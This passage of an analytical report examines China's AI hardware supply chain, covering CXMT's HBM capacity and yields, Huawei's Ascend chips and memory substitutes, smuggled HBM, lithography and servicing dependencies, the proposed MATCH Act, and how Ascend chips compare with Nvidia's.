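China depends mostly on CXMT to replace the foreign memory. Wang and colleagues estimate its capacity as follows, in wafer starts per month:

| End of year | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT should have almost as much total wafer capacity as Micron, the largest American memory maker, at the end of 2026. But it has assigned few wafers to HBM because ordinary memory is more profitable. A worldwide shortage raised CXMT's average DRAM price by about 57 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and its operating margin reached about 70 percent. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) from its stock market listing on factories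 and research, but its prospectus did not mention HBM.

Wang and colleagues still forecast a twentyfold increase in HBM wafers in three years, partly because they expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM. If DRAM prices fell, CXMT would also lose less by switching to HBM.

Export controls on tools make the switch harder but do not prevent it. According to Epoch AI, the controls cover the machines that fill the vias with metal and the American machines that etch them, but not the etching machines made by Japan's Tokyo Electron. Tools for thinning and sawing wafers face few or no restrictions. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the controls also covered the best stacking machines, but that older ones could do the work more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024, expecting Washington to put it on the Entity List, but Washington left it off.

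CXMT began risk production of HBM3E, meaning small runs before the process is fully proven, in August 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu. By the start of September, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory, Tom's Hardware reported. At the end of October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT's yield was 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). One of them said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months.

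HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian hardware site, splits the yield into 30 percent for the dies and 70 percent for the later steps, which gives 21 percent overall. That is close to what Wang and colleagues had assumed in June for HBM3, which is easier to make.

Estimates from early December differ more. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, reports that Morgan Stanley put the HBM3E yield at about 40 percent and dated the start of mass production to November, while Nomura estimated a yield of about 25 percent after final testing. The banks may have measured different things. If Morgan Stanley's 40 percent covers only the dies, a stacking yield of 70 percent would make the overall yield 28 percent, close to Nomura's estimate.

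The number of memory stacks a wafer provides depends heavily on yield. A wafer with room for 500 memory dies could provide at most 62 stacks of eight. At 21 percent yield it provides 13, at 40 percent 25, and at SK Hynix's 70 percent 44. If the yield stays at 21 percent, the 30,000 wafers a month that CXMT may be starting by the end of 2026 would provide only as many stacks as about 9,000 of SK Hynix's.

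CXMT's yield will probably improve. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of 10 to 20 percent, and the industry now puts both at around 70 percent. Some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50 to 70 percent in the second quarter of 2027, 장 reports. Even the low end of that range would require CXMT to double its yield from 25 percent in about half a year, with a more restricted choice of tools than the Korean companies had. CXMT also needs a place to stack the dies, and the opening of its 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

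Other Chinese companies add little HBM so far. XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, is starting to make it, and Epoch AI assumes XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells everything to Huawei. JHICC and Swaysure, two other memory makers, could have significant capacity by 2030. Epoch AI thinks CXMT's HBM capacity could grow tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030 if the company triples its total capacity and raises HBM's share of it from 9 percent to more than 30 percent.

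### Small batches or volume production?

Sources conflict on whether any Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. Downing wrote on 25 November that none did (*The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, 2026). Ten days later, Morgan Stanley reported that CXMT had been mass-producing it since November. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 950DTs with domestic memory, which at four stacks per chip implies close to a million Chinese stacks in 2026. Patel and colleagues had forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million that year.

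Both Downing and Morgan Stanley could be right, because production takes time. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. If CXMT started large numbers of HBM3E wafers in November, the first accelerators with that memory would be ready around April 2027.

Epoch AI's number for 2026 is harder to reconcile with Downing's account. The Chinese stacks in this year's 950DTs would have to come mostly from earlier production, and in June Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply even eight-layer HBM3 steadily. Huawei does ship chips with what it calls its own HBM, but it hasn't said who makes it, so outsiders may be missing some production. There is good evidence of small-scale production, but a million stacks in 2026 would be surprising. Even a million would hold only about a ninth as much memory as the foreign stockpile did.

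### Huawei's substitutes

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage. Its two versions have the same compute dies, but the 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 memory and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0. Huawei presented both memories in September 2025 as HBM of its own design, and described HiBL as more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026).

Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM in the usual sense. Its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second is half that of the 910C, which has the same capacity. In an image that supposedly shows the 950PR, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM. Epoch AI thinks they are closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large amounts when the 950PR went into production in early 2026, and it may also have developed a special design for Huawei.

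Slower memory does little harm in prefill, so Huawei can save its HBM for the chip that handles decode. In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed this slower kind of memory as unsuitable for serving leading models at scale or for training them with modern reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by writing huge numbers of answers. Their objection still holds for decode, which makes up most of the work in both serving and this kind of training. The 950PR lets a data centre serve its users with fewer HBM chips, but the data centre still needs some chips with fast memory for decode.

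HiZQ 2.0 has to deliver 4 terabytes a second, or 1 terabyte from each of four stacks. With the standard 1,024 data lines per stack, each line would need to carry about 7.8 billion bits a second. Standard HBM3 reaches 6.4 billion, so four stacks would deliver only about 3.3 terabytes a second. If CXMT's HBM3E performs only as well as HBM3, Huawei would need better stacks or more data lines to meet its specification.

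Huawei is working on a custom HBM with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4 and four times as many as HBM3E. The preliminary programme of ISSCC, a leading chip conference, lists a Huawei paper on the design for February 2027. With that many lines, a stack could match HBM3E's 1.2 terabytes a second even if each line carried only 2.4 billion bits a second, a quarter of the HBM3E speed. Wang and colleagues expect custom designs by Huawei and CXMT to close the bandwidth gap with standard HBM.

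But the design could be difficult to manufacture. It has five layers, and the factory bonds whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks, so it can't select the good dies first, as it does for ordinary HBM. The paper's title mentions memory controllers, so one layer probably holds control circuits and the other four hold memory. If 90 percent of the memory dies work, 66 percent of the stacks will have four good ones. If only 35 percent work, as Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM dies, 1.5 percent of the stacks will. Spare memory cells can rescue some faulty dies, but the method still requires a much higher die yield than CXMT seems to have.

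### Higher prices and smuggled memory

Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers raised their prices in the summer of 2026 as HBM became more expensive, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), published that September. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months before, depending on the contract. The price of Cambricon's next chip rose by 20 to 30 percent, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by similar amounts, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

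HBM probably explains only part of the rise in chip prices. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and that of the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (2026). That is an increase of at least a third for the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, and at least 22 percent for the 910C. The general DRAM shortage has made ordinary memory expensive too, and domestic chipmakers can charge more because so few Nvidia chips are entering China.

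Prices for smuggled HBM have risen far more. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Information. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000 at that price, more than 40 percent of the price Huawei quoted for the whole card in September.

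Nobody knows how much HBM reaches China this way. Epoch AI estimates that it is enough for about 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but calls this highly speculative. Epoch AI took the published revenue of two distributors suspected of selling HBM to China and counted everything above their normal revenue as smuggled memory. It then converted that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each and assumed that 80 percent goes to Huawei. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack costs $360, which fits the broker's price of a year ago. At $4,000 a stack, the price is $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors now charge anything like that, the same revenue represents far fewer stacks, and the estimate is too high. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every other seller. The Information could not establish the total. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix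 said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

Huawei apparently expects to need foreign memory for its next chip too. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers the Ascend 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Samsung's and SK Hynix's standard stacks wouldn't fit a chip designed only for Huawei's 4,096-line memory, so at least some 960DTs presumably use an ordinary HBM connection. Huawei has brought the 960DT's launch forward to the first quarter of 2027, so HBM3E wafers that CXMT started in November would be finished too late for the first of these chips.

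## How much of the hardware is made in China

Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, but foreign factories made the most valuable parts of at least some units. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several samples and found logic dies from TSMC and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* adds that the memory was HBM2E, the type that makes up most of China's stockpile.

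People who call a chip "domestic" may mean that a Chinese company designed it, that Chinese factories made its dies, or that those factories use Chinese machines and materials. The 910C samples were Chinese mainly in design. SMIC in Shanghai makes the dies for the newer Ascend 950, but it prints them with Dutch lithography machines.

### The dies from TSMC

A 2020 US rule stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so Huawei bought them through another company. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC, and the dies went into Huawei's Ascend chips. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC die in the Ascend 910B. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies.

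Those two estimates are consistent. If a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000, Sophgo's order bought 50,000 wafers, enough for about 4 million dies the size of the 910C's. Getting 2.9 million working dies from them would require a yield of about 72 percent, which is plausible for TSMC on a mature process. SMIC's yield for a die that large may be only 18 percent.

The stock of TSMC dies was big enough to supply every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million if one package in five failed. According to SemiAnalysis, as quoted by TechPowerUp, every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had examined by early 2025 contained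 TSMC dies, which a stock of this size would explain. But only a few chips were examined, and some later ones probably had SMIC dies.

If Huawei had used only TSMC dies until the end of 2025, it would have had about 440,000 left, enough for about 180,000 of the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026. To replace all 2.9 million TSMC dies at its estimated yield, SMIC would need 17,000 wafers a month for a year, most of the advanced capacity that Nikkei's sources thought all of China had.

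Huawei now depends on SMIC for new dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data centre chips because it would yield too few dies of the size they need. Yet TrendForce reported that Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR, which SMIC makes on N+3, in the same quarter. Low yield makes a chip expensive, but a company can still sell it if customers have few alternatives.

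The domestic share of Huawei's output has therefore risen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026, about 990,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips could combine SMIC dies with Chinese HBM. These chips would provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 57 percent of Huawei's total compute. The real share could be lower, because Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high.

### Machines and materials

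Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. It had bought almost none in 2022, and by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of the machines were for new factories, and others were for engineers to take apart and copy. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, does much of the copying. It had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025.

China depends on imports most for **lithography**. The Dutch company ASML leads the market, and its NXT:1980 can print 7 nm-class chips. The NXT:1980 is an immersion DUV machine, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to focus more finely. According to Patel and colleagues, China could still import it in September 2025, even for some SMIC plants. FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that lobbies for tighter controls, says Chinese chipmakers have bought hundreds of older DUV machines. In April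 2026, the chairman of the House China committee wrote that ASML planned to ship more starting that autumn (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026).

China's best-known lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), has sold machines for chips of about 90 nm, several generations behind the leading edge. Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to SiCarrier, may be closer. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which is designed for 28 nm chips. With multipatterning, such a machine could in principle print a 7 nm-class chip, but it would have to align each exposure to within a few nanometres, thousands of times a day.

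**Etching** machines remove material from the wafer, and **deposition** machines add it. Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead this market, but Chinese companies have made more progress here than in lithography. Reuters reported that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, was testing its etching machines on a 7 nm line at SMIC in late 2025. It also reported that Beijing requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, but relaxes the rule for advanced lines because domestic machines are not ready for every step.

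Chinese machines can also contain foreign parts. Patel and colleagues point out that Switzerland does not restrict exports of some of the vacuum equipment its companies make for chip tools, so those companies can keep selling it to China.

**Photoresist** is the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern on the wafer. Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, dominate the grades used in immersion lithography. Chinese suppliers are well established in resists for older processes but much weaker in immersion grades. Photoresist usually keeps for only months, so a chipmaker can't build a long-lasting stockpile as Huawei did with memory. If Japan stopped exports, Chinese factories could run short of resist well before their machines wore out.

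**Chip design software** comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and from Siemens. The leading Chinese supplier is Empyrean. Huawei lost normal access to American software when the US government put it on the Entity List in 2019. In 2023 it said it had developed tools with Chinese partners for chips of 14 nm and above. Huawei has since designed several 7 nm-class chips, so it must have better tools of its own, old copies of foreign ones, or both. The loss of normal access to American software has not stopped Huawei from developing its Ascend chips.

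**Hybrid bonders** join two pieces of silicon by their copper pads, without solder. Huawei needs them for its plan to stack logic dies. The Dutch company Besi leads in machines that bond single dies to a wafer, and EV Group of Austria makes machines that bond whole wafers. Epoch AI finds that US export controls cover neither type. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, which may reflect stockpiling as well as use. Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing is the leading Chinese maker of machines that polish wafers flat enough to bond. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its products, so Chinese engineers have experience with the method, though memory chips run cooler and tolerate more faults than an Ascend.

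### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025, partly by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

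Generating EUV light is an achievement, but a production machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, because ordinary lenses absorb the light. Reuters reported that the team was struggling to match the optics that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The machine must also run reliably enough to process wafers all day. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers did not begin selling chips made with EUV until 2019. The Chinese team should need less time, since it knows the method works and can study parts from older ASML machines.

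As of 2026, Epoch AI still doesn't expect China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive until after 2030. Even if the prototype prints working chips by 2028, SMIC would need many such machines to change its output much. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

### Optical modules, switches and server processors

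China is much stronger in the equipment that connects the chips. Optical modules turn electrical signals into light and back, and Huawei's large systems need thousands of them. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the world's biggest suppliers and also sell to American data centres. But many of their fastest modules contain American signal-processing chips and American or Japanese lasers. Chinese companies make slower lasers in quantity, and some simpler modules don't need the signal-processing chip, so a cluster designer can rely less on these foreign parts by accepting slower or shorter links.

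Huawei also designs its own switches, which direct traffic between AI chips, and its own server processors, which prepare data and manage the work. Who manufactures them is less clear. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made the switch chips for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, that shell companies placed the orders, and that Huawei was stockpiling the chips. They believe the same of Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor, which uses TSMC's 5 nm process. Their claim about the switches remains an informed suspicion, because they don't publish evidence comparable to the teardowns of the 910C.

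If they are right, Huawei's networking is less independent than it looks. SMIC could make these chips on its own processes, but they would probably use more power, and making them would leave fewer wafers for Ascend and phone chips. Older processes would be good enough for some switches, so this is a smaller problem than replacing the Ascend dies.

### Domestic content, part by part

The table shows the position in late 2026. "At scale" means Chinese companies can make the part in the quantities their AI clusters need, even if their factories use foreign machines.

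| Part or input | Made in China? | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory (DRAM) | At scale | Imported lithography machines |
| Chip packaging | At scale | Some imported tools; losses on large packages |
| Optical modules | At scale | Fastest lasers and signal-processing chips |
| Ascend logic dies | In part | SMIC makes the 950's; the 910C has drawn on TSMC stock |
| HBM | In part | Mostly foreign stacks, from stock or smuggled |
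| Switch chips and server processors | In part | Chinese designs, some probably made by TSMC |
| Etching and deposition machines | In part | Some steps on advanced lines; components |
| Design software | In part | Tools for the most advanced chips |
| Hybrid bonders | Early stage | Dutch and Austrian machines |
| Photoresist for immersion lithography | Small amounts | Regular imports from Japan |
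| Immersion DUV machines | On trial | ASML machines, spare parts and servicing |
| EUV machines | Prototype only | China cannot import them |

The parts closest to the finished cluster are mostly Chinese, but dependence on foreign suppliers grows further back in the supply chain. This dependence limits growth more than current output, because foreign machines already in China keep working after a sales ban. However, existing factories could produce less if foreign suppliers stopped servicing those machines.

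### If servicing and spare parts stopped

FDD Action argues that lithography machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them, and that ending this support could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* presents the same argument, along with the counter-argument that ASML and Tokyo Electron have offices across China and that Chinese engineers could eventually take over the servicing and find domestic parts.

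Parts would probably be harder to replace than people. The laser chamber in a DUV machine wears out and needs regular replacement, and few suppliers outside ASML's supply chain could replace a damaged lens or wafer stage. Factories would lose capacity gradually as machines drifted out of alignment, stood idle for longer and were eventually stripped for parts to repair others. If a fifth of the remaining machines dropped out each year, about half would be left after three years.

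A cut-off would affect Ascend dies early, because their finest layers tolerate the least alignment error. SMIC could protect Ascend production for a while by taking parts and machines from its 28 nm lines, so customers for ordinary chips might face shortages first. CXMT, the main hope for Chinese HBM, also relies on imported lithography machines, so the supply of processors and memory could fall together. Finished Ascends would keep arriving for some months from wafers already in production. Packaging plants and optical module makers could keep operating, but with fewer chips to work with.

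A bill before Congress could bring this about. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to make allied countries match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The original version would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and restricted servicing at every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, according to a summary from Rep. Goodlander's office. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, FDD Action wrote. Later that month the sponsors narrowed the bill. Companies would still need licences to service equipment in the covered factories, but the government would no longer have to refuse them as a matter of policy, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

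On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes a softened MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The text also puts pressure on allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese factories, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Techkoll (*Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). These restrictions may fall well short of a complete cut-off, especially if the licensing approach from April has survived.

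As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not law, but the House could vote on it within days. The Dutch government opposes it, and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington to lobby against it. Morningstar estimates that ASML stands to lose 5 to 7 billion euros of sales in China but thinks it could sell most of those machines elsewhere, ABC News reported.

Any grace period would also give Chinese factories time to stock up on spare parts, as Chinese buyers did with HBM in the last month before the 2024 controls took full effect. The original bill's 150-day grace period would be about five times as long as that month.

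## Chinese AI chips compared with Nvidia's, and the plan to stack logic

Huawei's Ascend 950DT calculates about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 on 4-bit numbers, but has half its memory bandwidth. The 950DT now costs almost as much as the B300. Huawei plans to make its next chips faster mainly by putting more silicon into each package, and from 2030 by stacking logic dies.

### Specifications and dates

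AI chips calculate faster when each number is stored in fewer bits. The formats FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number, and halving the bits usually at least doubles the speed. Developers train models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats and increasingly run them in 4-bit ones, so a chip's speed means little unless the format is known.

The table gives speed in petaFLOP/s and both kinds of bandwidth in terabytes a second. The link column shows the rate at which a chip can send data to other chips, which is half the figure both companies advertise, because they count sending and receiving together.

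| Chip | Date | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth | Link, one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | none (FP16: 0.78) | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
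| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 4.0 |

The figures for the 950 come from a speech by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The figures for the later chips come from the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2026, as listed in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's specifications and Epoch AI.

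In 2025 Huawei planned to launch the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), rotating chairman David Wang announced new dates, which bring the 960DT forward by three quarters and the 960PR by one. But launch dates are a poor guide to volume. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that a chip launched at the end of 2027 would be widely available only in 2028.

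Huawei also changed the specifications. Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR will have twice the FP4 speed Huawei had promised. The 970's FP4 speed rose from 8 to 14 petaFLOP/s, while its FP8 speed fell from 4 to 3.6. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers needs only about a quarter of the area of an 8-bit one, so adding FP4 speed takes relatively little chip area. Nvidia made a similar choice with the B300, which is three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8. The change helps Huawei's customers more with running models than with training them.

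Huawei lists 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth for the 960DT. Eight twelve-layer stacks of HBM3E would provide exactly that, since each holds 36 gigabytes and delivers 1.2 terabytes a second. If that is the design, each 960DT needs twice as many stacks as a 950DT, and they must be taller and faster than any CXMT is known to make in quantity. That would explain why Huawei has told customers to expect Korean memory in this chip.

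### How the gap changes with the measure

The next table shows Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's for two pairs of chips that are close in date. A number below 1 means Huawei is ahead.

| Measure | B300 / Ascend 950DT | Rubin / Ascend 960DT |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 6.75 | 8.75 |
| FP8 speed | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Memory size | 2 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | 2.3 |
| Link, one way | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Huawei's chips are closest to Nvidia's in memory and links and furthest behind in arithmetic. The 960DT can read 2.4 bytes from memory for every thousand FP4 operations it can do, compared with 0.6 for Nvidia's Rubin. *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980* (Violante, 2026) describes the chip as favouring bandwidth over raw speed. This suits decode, but much of the extra bandwidth would go unused in prefill and training.

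Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card that also has 2 petaFLOP/s at FP4 and 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. On paper, Huawei has matched a current Nvidia product, though not one that Nvidia sells as its best AI chip.

Forecasts of the gap depend on which chips the forecaster compares. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Dividing Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s by the 2 of Huawei's 950 gives that ratio, as does dividing the 70 of a fast version of Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, by the 960's 4. But Rubin Ultra's denser racks have reportedly been delayed to 2028, and Huawei has moved the 960DT forward. If Huawei keeps to its dates, Nvidia's FP4 lead will be closer to 9 times in early 2027, and the 960PR would reduce it to 4.4 times later that year for customers who can work with that chip's slow memory.

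The lag in years also depends on the measure. The 960DT, planned for 2027, would match the FP8 speed of the H100 from 2022. At FP4, Epoch AI thought the 970 would be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 came out. On the new roadmap, the 960PR would do so in less than three years. The lag in memory bandwidth is shorter still. The 960DT would overtake the B200 and B300, which each have 8 terabytes per second, a little over two years after the B200 came out.

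### Did the 950 go backwards?

McGuire noticed that the 950 scores lower than the older 910C on the measure used in US export rules. That measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The 910C scores about 12,500 (780 × 16) and the 950 scores 8,000 (1,000 × 8). McGuire took the lower score as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier chips.

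Most of the drop comes from the smaller dies. The 910C has 1,330 square millimetres of compute silicon and the 950 about 800, so the score per square millimetre rose slightly, from 9.4 to 10. The 950 seems to have some of its input and output circuits on separate dies, which slightly inflates its score per square millimetre. McGuire's explanation is still partly right, since Huawei probably chose smaller dies because of SMIC's yield.

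Peak speed does not capture several of the 950's improvements. For many customers it is faster than the 910C, which has no hardware for FP8 and so has to run an FP8 model at its slower 16-bit speed or convert the model to 8-bit integers. Huawei also used some of the 950's limited area to make it easier to program. Earlier Ascends mostly applied one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. The 950 can also run many small threads that each handle their own data, which is how programs for Nvidia's chips work. It can fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes, while earlier chips fetched 512 bytes even if a program needed only a few.

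Huawei openly lists a chip with a performance score of 8,000. By McGuire's account, the highest score US export rules allowed was about a ninth of the H200's, or roughly 1,800. These figures conflict with the suspicion of some industry experts, reported in Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), that Huawei understates its chips' performance to keep them formally below US export thresholds.

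### Speed and bandwidth per dollar

A weaker chip can still be good value if it is cheap enough. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar as the 950DT, and the two chips offered the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) by September 2026. If that price includes the 60 percent increase that The Straits Times reported, the earlier price was about $23,000, close to Epoch AI's assumption. The table also lists the 950PR at 80,000 yuan and the 910C at 110,000 yuan, the low ends of their reported September price ranges.

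| Chip and price | FP4 speed per dollar (gigaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (megabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 338 | 200 |
| 950DT at $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 100 | 200 |
| 950DT at $37,255 | 54 | 107 |
| 950PR at $11,900 | 168 | 134 |
| 910C at $16,400 | none | 195 |

At the new price, the B300 provides 6.3 times as much FP4 speed per dollar as the 950DT, and 1.9 times as much bandwidth. The 950DT now costs nearly as much as the B300, so the gap per dollar is almost as wide as the gap per chip.

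The 950DT is also poor value compared with Huawei's other chips. The 910C, with its old foreign memory, provides almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar. The 950PR has the same compute dies as the 950DT and costs about $25,000 less. At the price of smuggled HBM, the 950DT's four stacks would account for $16,000 of the difference. Much of the rest may be a premium that customers will pay for the only new Huawei chip with fast memory.

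Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300, so the table roughly shows how much more a Chinese developer pays than an American one for the same peak performance. The full cost of a cluster also includes electricity, buildings and networks, and weaker chips need more of all three.

### More silicon in each package

On Huawei's roadmap, FP8 speed roughly doubles with each generation. A chip designer can achieve this with denser transistors, more silicon area, or better circuits and a higher clock speed that get more work out of each transistor. Density will contribute little, because Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3, and the 970's N+4 process is only about 20 percent denser than N+3.

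If the circuits stay equally efficient, the 960 needs twice the 950's compute silicon, or 1,600 square millimetres. That would be four dies of the 950's size, and about as much silicon as Nvidia uses in Blackwell. The 970 is 3.6 times as fast as the 950 at FP8, but its process is 1.2 times as dense, so it would need three times the 950's compute silicon, or six dies of the same size. More efficient circuits could reduce these numbers, but Huawei would need very large improvements to avoid adding any dies.

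Joining several small dies avoids the poor yield of large ones, because the factory can test each die and discard the bad ones before packaging. But the package gets harder to make. Every extra die or memory stack has thousands of connections that can fail, and a larger package bends more as it heats and cools. If a package with two dies and four stacks works 80 percent of the time, and each part adds the same risk of failure, a package with four dies and eight stacks would work only 64 percent of the time.

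Each failure would also cost more, since it would waste eight HBM3E stacks worth $32,000 at the smuggled price of $4,000 each. In this example, the same supply of dies and stacks would produce 20 percent less working compute than if Huawei had built the smaller chips.

Bigger packages don't increase total computing output, even when they all work. A wafer that provides 49 working dies is enough for 24 chips with two dies each or 12 chips with four. A fixed supply of HBM also supports the same total speed in either the 950DT or the 960DT, because both have 1 petaFLOP/s of FP8 speed for every 144 gigabytes of HBM. Doubling the speed per chip therefore adds little to China's compute as long as dies or HBM are scarce.

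Huawei still has good reasons to combine dies in one package. Data moves between them much faster, and with much less energy, than between chips in different racks. A cluster with half as many chips also needs fewer links, switches and optical modules.

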